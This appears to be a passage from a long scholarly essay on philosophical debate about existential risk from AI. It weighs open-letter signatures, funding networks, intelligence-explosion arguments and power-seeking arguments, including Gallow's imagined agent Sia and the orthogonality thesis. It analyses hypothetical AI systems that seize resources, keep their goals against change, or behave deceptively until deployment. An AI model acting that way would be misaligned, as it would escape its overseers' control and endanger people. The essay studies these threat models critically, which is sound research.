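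*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the institute's press release, names scientists, politicians, clergy, actors and a duke, but describes none of them as an academic philosopher. In its summary of its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the institute warns that companies may replace humans in more and more roles and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, but does not mention extinction.

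### Why signatures don't show how many agree

Unlike a poll, a list of signatures doesn't record how many people were asked, so it can't show what share of philosophers agree. Even if all of the roughly 30 philosophers who signed the statement on extinction were among the 7,685 whom Bourget and Chalmers invited to their survey, they would make up about 0.4% of that group. The rest may agree, disagree or have no opinion.

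Suppose that 1,000 philosophers heard about the statement. If 600 of them agreed with it and 5% of those signed, the list would have 30 names. It would also have 30 names if only 60 agreed and half of those signed. The number of signatures alone therefore doesn't show whether most philosophers who knew about the statement agreed with it.

A longer list doesn't solve this problem. The statement on superintelligence had 134,015 signatures in a 2026 count by the Future of Life Institute, about 17 times the number of philosophers Bourget and Chalmers invited to their survey. That total could include all of those philosophers or none of them.

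Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark then said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. He also said that "experts want to ban it". The list of signatories shows that some experts do, but unlike a poll, it doesn't show what share of them do.

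People who agree with a letter may still not sign it because they dislike its wording or the other names on it, or because they never sign petitions. Others sign because colleagues they respect have done so, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of independent judgement. A letter also lists only its supporters, so sceptics such as David Thorstad can't record their disagreement on it.

Organisers could publish whom they had asked, so that readers could work out what share signed. If the Center had approached 40 philosophers and 30 had signed, that would suggest wide agreement among those it approached, though it might have chosen people it expected to agree. If it had approached 2,000 and got 30 signatures, the list would be much weaker evidence of agreement. Organisers could also ask signatories again every few years. Mowshowitz would like this done for the statement on extinction,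 because he thinks many people's views on AI risk have become much worse since 2023.

### Institutes and funders

The philosophers who sign letters about AI risk and those who write about it often belong to the same small network. Much of the early literature came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and, according to his *CV*, directed until 2024, the year it closed. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), a history of the field, Burden and colleagues centre their account of the 2000s on Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They think the publicity around Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

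*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from another Oxford institute, the Global Priorities Institute, lists earlier attempts to model the threat from AI and names eight authors. Six of the eight signed the statement on extinction, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation that published it. Four of the eight (Bostrom, Hendrycks, Joseph Carlsmith and Richard Ngo) are also cited in the first footnote of the pause letter.

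People who think AI is dangerous have a reason both to write about the danger and to sign letters about it, so some overlap between writers and signatories is to be expected. The same is probably true of climate scientists. But because of this overlap, a philosopher's article, a citation of it and the philosopher's signature are not three separate pieces of evidence.

Five employees of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on AI risk, signed the statement on extinction. They included Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive at the time, and the philosopher Carlsmith. The pause letter cites Carlsmith's study of whether AI systems will seek power. The Center for AI Safety says its mission includes "field-building", which means bringing more people into a line of research, so it tries to increase the number of worried experts as well as publicise that number.

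A funder can affect what the literature looks like without telling anyone what to conclude. Suppose 20 out of 100 philosophers are worried about AI, and a foundation hires ten of those 20 to study the risk full-time. All ten are sincere and none has changed their mind. But a reader who consults only the full-time specialists will find that all of them are worried, although only 20% of the profession is.

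One reply is that the same funders also pay critics. Thorstad, for example, argued against some of the main claims about AI risk while working at the Global Priorities Institute. This shows that the institute tolerated dissent and counts against the suspicion that it was buying conclusions. To find out whether funding had skewed the literature as a whole, one would need to know how much money went to critics and how much to people who were already worried.

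Academic journals also give critics more room than open letters do. The journal *Philosophy of AI* devoted a volume to the paper *AI Survival Stories*, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer each contribution in detail in their reply. One critic had defended the view that humanity will survive because developers will succeed in giving AI systems human values. Such an exchange shows readers what the parties disagree about, which they cannot learn from a list of people who signed an open letter.

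A stronger reply is that who paid for an argument doesn't affect how good it is, since anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. That is a good reason to judge Carlsmith's study on its merits, but it doesn't justify relying on the number of philosophers who agree with it. Relying on that number means using their opinions as evidence in place of the argument, so it matters a great deal how independent those opinions are. Funding can also affect which arguments get written. If a foundation pays for twenty papers that develop the case for concern and two that attack it, each paper may be well argued, but readers will know one side of the debate much better.

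### Jobs for philosophers of AI

Universities are a growing source of money for philosophers who work on AI. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) counted advertisements on PhilJobs, the main job board for academic philosophy in the English-speaking world. The share that mentioned AI or a related term, such as machine learning or robotics, rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025.

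Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the advertisements, and Lassiter checked samples for mistakes. The checks suggest that about 11% of the advertisements still classed as AI-related have little to do with AI, and most of these are from before 2019. The search also missed some relevant ones, such as those that mentioned algorithmic fairness but none of the chosen keywords. Lassiter puts the uncertainty for any one year at 10 to 15%, which is too small to explain a sixteenfold increase and would place the 2025 figure between about 14% and 18%.

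AI's share of advertised philosophy jobs peaked in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, then fell and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the fall to universities advertising more posts of other kinds as they recovered from the pandemic, while the number of AI jobs stayed about the same. Since 2017, more of the AI posts have been tenure-track than fixed-term, which suggests that departments see AI as a lasting part of the subject.

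None of this shows that philosophers are becoming more worried about extinction. A department seeking an AI specialist may want someone to teach engineers about bias in hiring software, or to study whether machines can be conscious. The person it appoints may think that talk of extinction distracts from both.

The growth in jobs could make the opinions of philosophers of AI more informative. When one job in six mentions AI, many people will enter the field because they need a job, not because they are already worried, which weakens the selection effect. Suppose again that half of all philosophers take the risk seriously. If they were one and a half times as likely as the others to specialise in AI, they would make up 60% of the specialists, compared with 80% if they were four times as likely. The new specialists would have another bias, since few people want to conclude that their own subject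 is unimportant, but they could believe AI is important without believing it is likely to kill everyone.

AI companies are hiring philosophers too. Steinbauer (2026), in the *News* column of the magazine Philosophy Now, reports growing demand from technology companies for people trained in ethics and reasoning. As evidence, she cites American figures for 2024, when 5.1% of philosophy graduates and 7% of computer science graduates were unemployed. But those figures cover jobs of every kind, and the gap could be due to a poor market for programmers. They don't show how many philosophers AI companies employ, or what those philosophers think about the risk.

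It is unclear which way such a job would bias someone. A philosopher at OpenAI or Anthropic who says that AI could cause human extinction is repeating what the company's chief executive has signed, whereas saying that the company should stop building more capable systems would mean arguing against its business. We should therefore expect pressure from employers to affect what these philosophers say about policy more than what they say about the size of the risk.

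Daniel Kokotajlo, a former doctoral student in philosophy, signed the statement on extinction while he worked at OpenAI. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence after leaving, and recalled hearing colleagues say they needed to sell the public on advanced AI or people would not let them build it. The second statement did not exist while he was there, so his case doesn't show that the job had kept him quiet. It does suggest that anyone who polls philosophers at AI companies should promise them anonymity and ask about the risk and the policy separately.

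## Whether AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity

The case for concern starts from the premise that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The best-known philosophical defences of this premise rely on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems until they far exceed human abilities. Some critics think that machines cannot have human-level intelligence, or cannot have motives of their own, however well they are engineered. Others accept that machines may reach human-level intelligence but expect progress to be too slow for an explosion.

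### Good's idea and Chalmers's three steps

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in the 1960s. In a passage that Burden and colleagues quote, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called it the last invention humans would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

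Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the idea into steps, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within further decades, there will be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

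Each step holds only if nothing prevents people or AI systems from using their abilities. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research could prevent them from doing so.

Chalmers has two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to copy its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He then expects AI to become more intelligent than humans, because engineers can usually improve a method that works, for instance by giving a learning algorithm more training. Human reproduction is an exception, since getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent.

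The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI systems is 10% more capable than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the systems are more than a hundred times as capable as at the start. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the more likely obstacle is that people, or the AI systems themselves, will choose not to build the next generation.

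The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define his terms. The published article defines them only by comparison with humans and mice, which assumes that humans, mice and machines all fall on one scale of intelligence. Chalmers replies that the argument can do without the concept of general intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. This ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Whether it does is an open question, and Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

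### How fast an explosion could be

Faster computers could shorten the process. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit.

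In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled the speed of an explosion with a fraction, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI system does most of the design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. Just under 18 months after the start, the system is a thousand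 times as intelligent as it was, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value.

Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI system might be easy to make more intelligent. It might absorb the contents of a huge library, run on more hardware, or need only one clever change to its software. He expects the step from human level to superintelligence to take anything from minutes to a few years. If it were that quick, the leading project could gain control of the world before others caught up.

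A philosopher can accept Bostrom's model of a fast intelligence explosion and still think it is a century away. Bostrom himself expected human-level AI later than the AI researchers he polled did, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, points out in a reply to Bostrom's critics, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Bostrom thought the researchers gave too little probability to human-level AI still not existing in 2075 or even 2100.

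### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought, because the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. People learn to ride a bicycle with their bodies, for example, and cannot write the skill down as a set of instructions.

Chalmers replies that this would rule out only one kind of machine. Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be another kind of mechanical system, perhaps one that works like a neural network, which learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. If so, engineers could build an artificial system of that kind. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers similarly replies that engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes.

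The reply has become stronger since 2010, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules by which they produce an answer. A follower of Dreyfus could still argue that a system without a body will always lack some human skills. But a skill such as balance isn't needed to break into a computer network, so the follower would have to show that a system without a body must fail at something essential for gaining power.

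### Searle on real motives

John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2014 and concluded that computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger". He accepted that behaviour is all that matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he argued that for a superintelligence to be a malicious threat, its malice has to be real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Programmers can make a computer act as if it had beliefs and desires, but in his view it has none, so it cannot be motivated to destroy anyone.

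The most common reply is that an AI's behaviour is enough to make it dangerous, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014). In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström develops this reply in more detail, starting from Searle's admission that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. He argues that such a duplicate would have internal states that play the same role as desires, even if Searle is right that they are not real desires. Häggström calls them "z-desires", where the z stands for zombie. Since a person can form a new desire to kill, the duplicate can form a new z-desire to kill, and acting on it would be just as deadly.

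Chess programs already do something similar on a small scale. They adjust the values they give to positions by playing many games against themselves. A program may come to favour positions with both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to, and it will then move its rooks there. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable system could not form a z-desire to remove humans who stood in its way. Whether it would depends on its goals, but Searle's argument doesn't rule this out.

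Harm doesn't require malice. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code in its algorithms. Bostrom had already said in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on whether machines could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something.

Consciousness might still be necessary for some kinds of thinking, and MIRI concedes that nobody understands it well enough to rule this out. If so, machines without consciousness would have to fail at some task, and researchers could look for that failure. Chess is not such a task, since the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, although Searle insisted that it could not literally play chess because it was not conscious.

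### Landgrebe and Smith on mathematical limits

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They make this argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), a revised edition of their 2022 book. Häggström's reply doesn't answer them because their claim is about behaviour itself.

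A follow-up paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), gives the reasoning. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no computer, however fast, can reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. The paper treats the human mind as a complex system. It argues that such systems evolve, depend on their context and have no stable set of possible states, and that mathematics can describe them only partially and for limited purposes.

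The argument's formal core concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one run of it for long enough shows how it behaves in general. Throwing a die is ergodic, because a long series of throws reveals the chance of a six. Landgrebe and Smith hold that complex systems generate processes that are not ergodic, which would make data about their past an unreliable guide to their future.

Even if all this is true of the mind, machines may still be able to outperform people. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith 2023) compares a computer model of the mind to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather. Yet computers using such emulations forecast the weather far better than any unaided human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. An AI system could likewise become powerful without reproducing a human mind if it outperformed people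 at the tasks they use to gain power.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas markets, politics and war are complex systems that no machine can model. But people can't model them adequately either, and some generals and investors still do better than others. A machine would only have to do better than its human rivals. Evolution is also a problem for their view, because it produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of it. They would need to explain why training an AI system could not do the same. They might say that evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, but that would only show that the task is hard.

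They also argue that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model a will mathematically. This argument resembles Searle's claim about motives. A chess program has no will in their sense, but it still selects moves that help it win.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems may approach human intelligence, but he argues that there is no good reason to expect them to improve quickly for long enough to become many times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary prediction, so he thinks its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence. Short bursts of rapid growth aren't enough evidence. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued, but growth slowed.

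Thorstad expects AI research to slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

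Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous but the rest can't be accelerated, the whole runs only ten times faster. Similarly, if researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish, an AI system that wrote all the code instantly would at most double the speed of their work. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which could not plausibly all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits make hardware harder to improve too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

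Lastly, more computing power doesn't bring proportionately more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

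These points weaken both Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average human and produced a computer where others would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that returns will stay high. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but worse at designing computers. Bostrom suggested that AI capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort had grown enormously, so the history of computer chips suggests that recalcitrance rises.

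### When diminishing returns stop an explosion

Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, because AI systems might increase the supply of research faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling in AI capability takes a year, and each doubling lets AI systems do twice as much research per month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, so progress speeds up. If each requires three times as much, they take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down.

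By Thorstad's own figure, the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took roughly 15% more research than the last, which gives a rough idea of how fast problems get harder. If AI systems did all the research, they could speed up progress in hardware as long as each doubling of capacity increased their research output by more than 15%.

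His point about linear gains suggests that they might not manage this for long. Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds one unit to an AI researcher's ability, which starts at five. The first doubling raises its ability by 20%, the second by about 17% and the third by only 14%, which is already too little. A defender of the explosion can reply that twice as much hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is cleverer. Thorstad can answer that they would still have to wait for the same factories and experiments. So the dispute depends largely on how much of AI research is thinking, which AI systems can do more of, and how much is limited by slow physical processes.

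### Slower growth and the path to power

The first premise can be true without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2% a year, but only twenty if it doubled every two years. He considers even the faster rate too slow for an intelligence explosion as usually described. But twenty years would still give governments very little time to adapt to a thousandfold increase.

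Slower growth makes a takeover harder to explain. Thorstad notes that rival projects would have more time to catch up and people would have more time to react, so one system would be less likely to dominate the world. He also doubts that less extreme abilities would be enough to threaten humanity. Carlsmith's study relies on AI systems that can hack computers, make money, influence people and gain access to weapons. But Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, so threatening humanity's survival takes more than the ability to do great damage.

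This is a good reason to demand more detail from people who predict a catastrophe. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it looks, because nuclear weapons don't react to what the survivors do. A group of AI systems trying to keep power could look for the survivors, repair its own equipment and try again. The first premise also doesn't require superhuman ability at everything. Many copies of a system with the skills of a good engineer, hacker and negotiator might together be able to do things that no single copy could.

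### What the systems of 2026 can show

New AI systems are evidence against an in-principle objection only if the objection implies that machines will fail at some particular task. By 2026, a single system could write software, work through difficult mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. This is strong evidence against the view that such work requires a body or a conscious mind. It doesn't affect Searle's view of the mind, because it doesn't show that the systems understand what they are doing.

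Landgrebe and Smith have not changed their position. When the first edition appeared in 2022, Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath" (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022). The publisher of the 2025 edition says the core argument "remains the same", and the title of the 2026 paper reflects the same view. New systems could prove them wrong if they mean that machines will never do some specific task. New systems are unlikely to disprove the weaker claim that no machine will ever reproduce a whole human mind, but that claim gives little reassurance about AI.

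Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat above one-half. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Systems developed since then make his first step easier to believe, but do less to support the proportionality thesis, on which his third step depends.

Rapid progress is not enough to show an intelligence explosion, because it may result from larger investments, for example in computing power. Burden and colleagues reproduce estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years between 1960 and 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. At the last rate, it would grow more than 4,000-fold in ten years. Developers who use that much more computing power should expect better systems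 even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

AI contributes to its own development. Burden and colleagues mention Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a programmer's comments into code, and later systems can do much more of a programmer's job. But nobody has yet shown that AI progress now sustains itself, and an AI company's use of AI to write its code is not enough to show it. Researchers would have to find that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, and that progress keeps accelerating after they allow for the extra money, chips and staff.

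Thorstad's objection therefore remains unresolved, although he wrote in 2024 that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would count strongly against his objection. If progress slowed whenever investment did, even with AI systems doing most of the research, that would support his view of bottlenecks. Even then, AI could still become extremely powerful, but people would have longer to prepare for it.

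## Whether powerful AI would act against human interests

The second premise of the case for concern is that we can't count on an AI system far more capable than any human to act in people's interests. A system that reliably did so would be no threat. Most philosophers who defend this premise rely on what Bales and colleagues call the problem of power-seeking: AI systems with any of a wide range of goals would have reason to gather power, and some would do so at humanity's expense.

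### An agent that calculates pi

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the argument on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Suppose Sia's only final goal, meaning the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The argument then has four steps:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). Sia's intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that it cares about people.
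2. Agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means (instrumental convergence). More computers, more electricity and its own survival would all help Sia to calculate digits, and they would help just as much if its goal were to make paperclips.
3. Developers can't reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, so they could build something like Sia by accident.
4. Sia would compete with humans for resources, win, and leave them dead or permanently powerless.

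Bales and colleagues also ask why anyone would use such a system. Some people may not take the danger seriously, and competition between companies or governments may leave too little time for safety work. A system may also behave well during development and become dangerous only afterwards, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

All four steps assume that AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith argues that they will, because systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated tasks. Eric Drexler, a researcher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Another argument that AI systems will have goals is that an agent without consistent preferences is easy to exploit. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a small fee for each swap until it is back with the option it started with.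 Bales and colleagues report that philosophers have challenged this argument, because an agent can avoid such traps without maximising anything. The AI agents of 2026 choose actions that advance a task over many hours, so they have goals in a loose sense, but this doesn't show that they have one fixed goal like Sia's.

In their review, Bales and colleagues treat the arguments from power-seeking and from an intelligence explosion as unsettled and don't rank one above the other. This fits their remark that there is little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. They mainly advise both sides to pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have.

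### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that high intelligence can be combined with a harmful goal. A brilliant surgeon could want to poison her patients, but it doesn't follow that surgeons probably do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The thesis can be used to rebut the view that superintelligence would automatically be kind, but not to estimate how likely it is to be hostile.

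In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for concern uses "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence covers everything humans can do with their minds, including thinking about which goals are worth having. Instrumental intelligence is only skill at reaching a given goal. In their view, AI needs general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the thesis can't support the case for concern, because it doesn't apply to the kind of AI that could escape human control.

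Müller and Cannon's example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, hugely improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't suppose it could realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If Sia can look beyond calculating pi and see that it needs power stations, it should also be able to ask whether more digits are worth having.

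Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a system could ask the question but would rarely change its goal as a result. Sia can compare goals only by how many digits each would lead it to calculate. It would calculate fewer if it switched to protecting ecosystems, so it would keep its present goal. Häggström's own example is an AI that wants only paperclips. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it gave up that goal, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it did, the first AI would comply, but only to get more paperclips. An AI can therefore reflect on its goals using only instrumental intelligence.

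Häggström responds to the idea that AlphaGo+++ can't have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a claim and accepting it. A superintelligent system can consider the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will lead it to reject that claim. It can also consider the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of wins at Go", the claim may be false. If "bad" means "a cause of suffering", the system can accept the claim and continue pursuing its goal, because suffering doesn't matter to that goal.

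A system that is extremely good at reaching its goals could escape human control whether or not it ever thinks about ethics, which answers the charge that the argument uses two senses of intelligence. But this doesn't show that a highly intelligent system would keep a bad goal. Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them acts on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. People who believe that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway seem to be counterexamples to the last one, though some philosophers would say that they don't really believe it's wrong. Bales and colleagues add that some intelligent people in history threatened large parts of humanity and never reconsidered their aims.

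Even if all three were true, humans might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this might turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse it.

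Someone unsure about these questions in moral philosophy should lower their estimate of the risk, but not to zero. Suppose a philosopher would put the risk at 10% if moral truths had no influence on AI, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they have enough influence to prevent a catastrophe. Her overall estimate should then be 8%. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed instrumental AI could do very great damage. They also say that their objection may be mistaken and that existential risk from AI deserves study.

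### What an agent with random goals would do

Something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly says he would have plenty of uses for the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for concern therefore requires not only that power would be useful to most agents, but also that many of them would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this catastrophic goal pursuit.

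To find out how much follows from rationality alone, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what Sia wants. Each possible outcome W gets a number D(W) for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. These numbers are random and independent of each other, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Sia then chooses the act A with the highest expected utility:

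EU(A) = sum over all outcomes W of D(W) × P(W if Sia does A)

Gallow proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. If its only options were to seize a power station or leave it alone, the odds would be even. When the agent has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers D(W) follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the expected utility of an act with a certain outcome also has a standard deviation of 1. For an act with two equally likely outcomes, the standard deviation is only about 0.7, because a very good outcome and a very bad one partly cancel out. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of several options. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia has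 about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable.

Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. For example, it might have to either take a prize today and end the game, or wait for one of nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will wait.

The remaining bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then pick A or B, or accept new desires that will make it pick A. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it has a two-in-three chance of keeping them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

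Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or self-improvement. An agent that likes to have more choices may even risk its life for them. For example, a Sia with random desires will often play Russian roulette if playing leads to further choices and the safe option ends the game. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, because they might be unable to control the goals of their improved successors. A Sia interested in pi might refuse to build a cleverer system because that system might not share its interest.

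None of the three biases clearly favours getting rid of humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to remove them might be very unpredictable. Such a world might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents create situations that call for decisions. And a small bias doesn't make an act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

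One reply to Gallow is that Sia can have no tendency to prefer any one plan to any other and still be very likely to take a first step that most plans share. Suppose nine of Sia's ten possible plans begin by acquiring more computers. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that Sia will begin by acquiring computers. Gallow can treat this as a case of the bias towards more choices. But if resources make many more plans possible in the real world, that bias may be close to what Bostrom had in mind. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that an act that opens up more choices may also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in the decision under discussion.

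Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires about different worlds are independent is also open to question. An agent that likes a world with a trillion known digits of pi will presumably like a world with two trillion, but on Gallow's assumption the two desires are unrelated. For any goal of the form "as much as possible of X", more resources will usually help. Gallow asks his critics which probability distribution they would use instead, which is a fair challenge, since nobody has a good way to count all possible goals.

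Gallow therefore succeeds against the view that rationality makes almost any superintelligent agent dangerous, whatever it wants. He doesn't show that Sia would be harmless if its goal were to calculate pi. That would depend on whether it wants a limited number of digits, what else it cares about, and what it could gain by harming people.

### What the power-seeking theorems show

The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. Their 2021 model has an agent that moves between states, each of which brings a reward. They define the power of a state s roughly as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

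power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward from the best course of action, R(s) is the reward for the starting state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more weight the agent gives to future rewards. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

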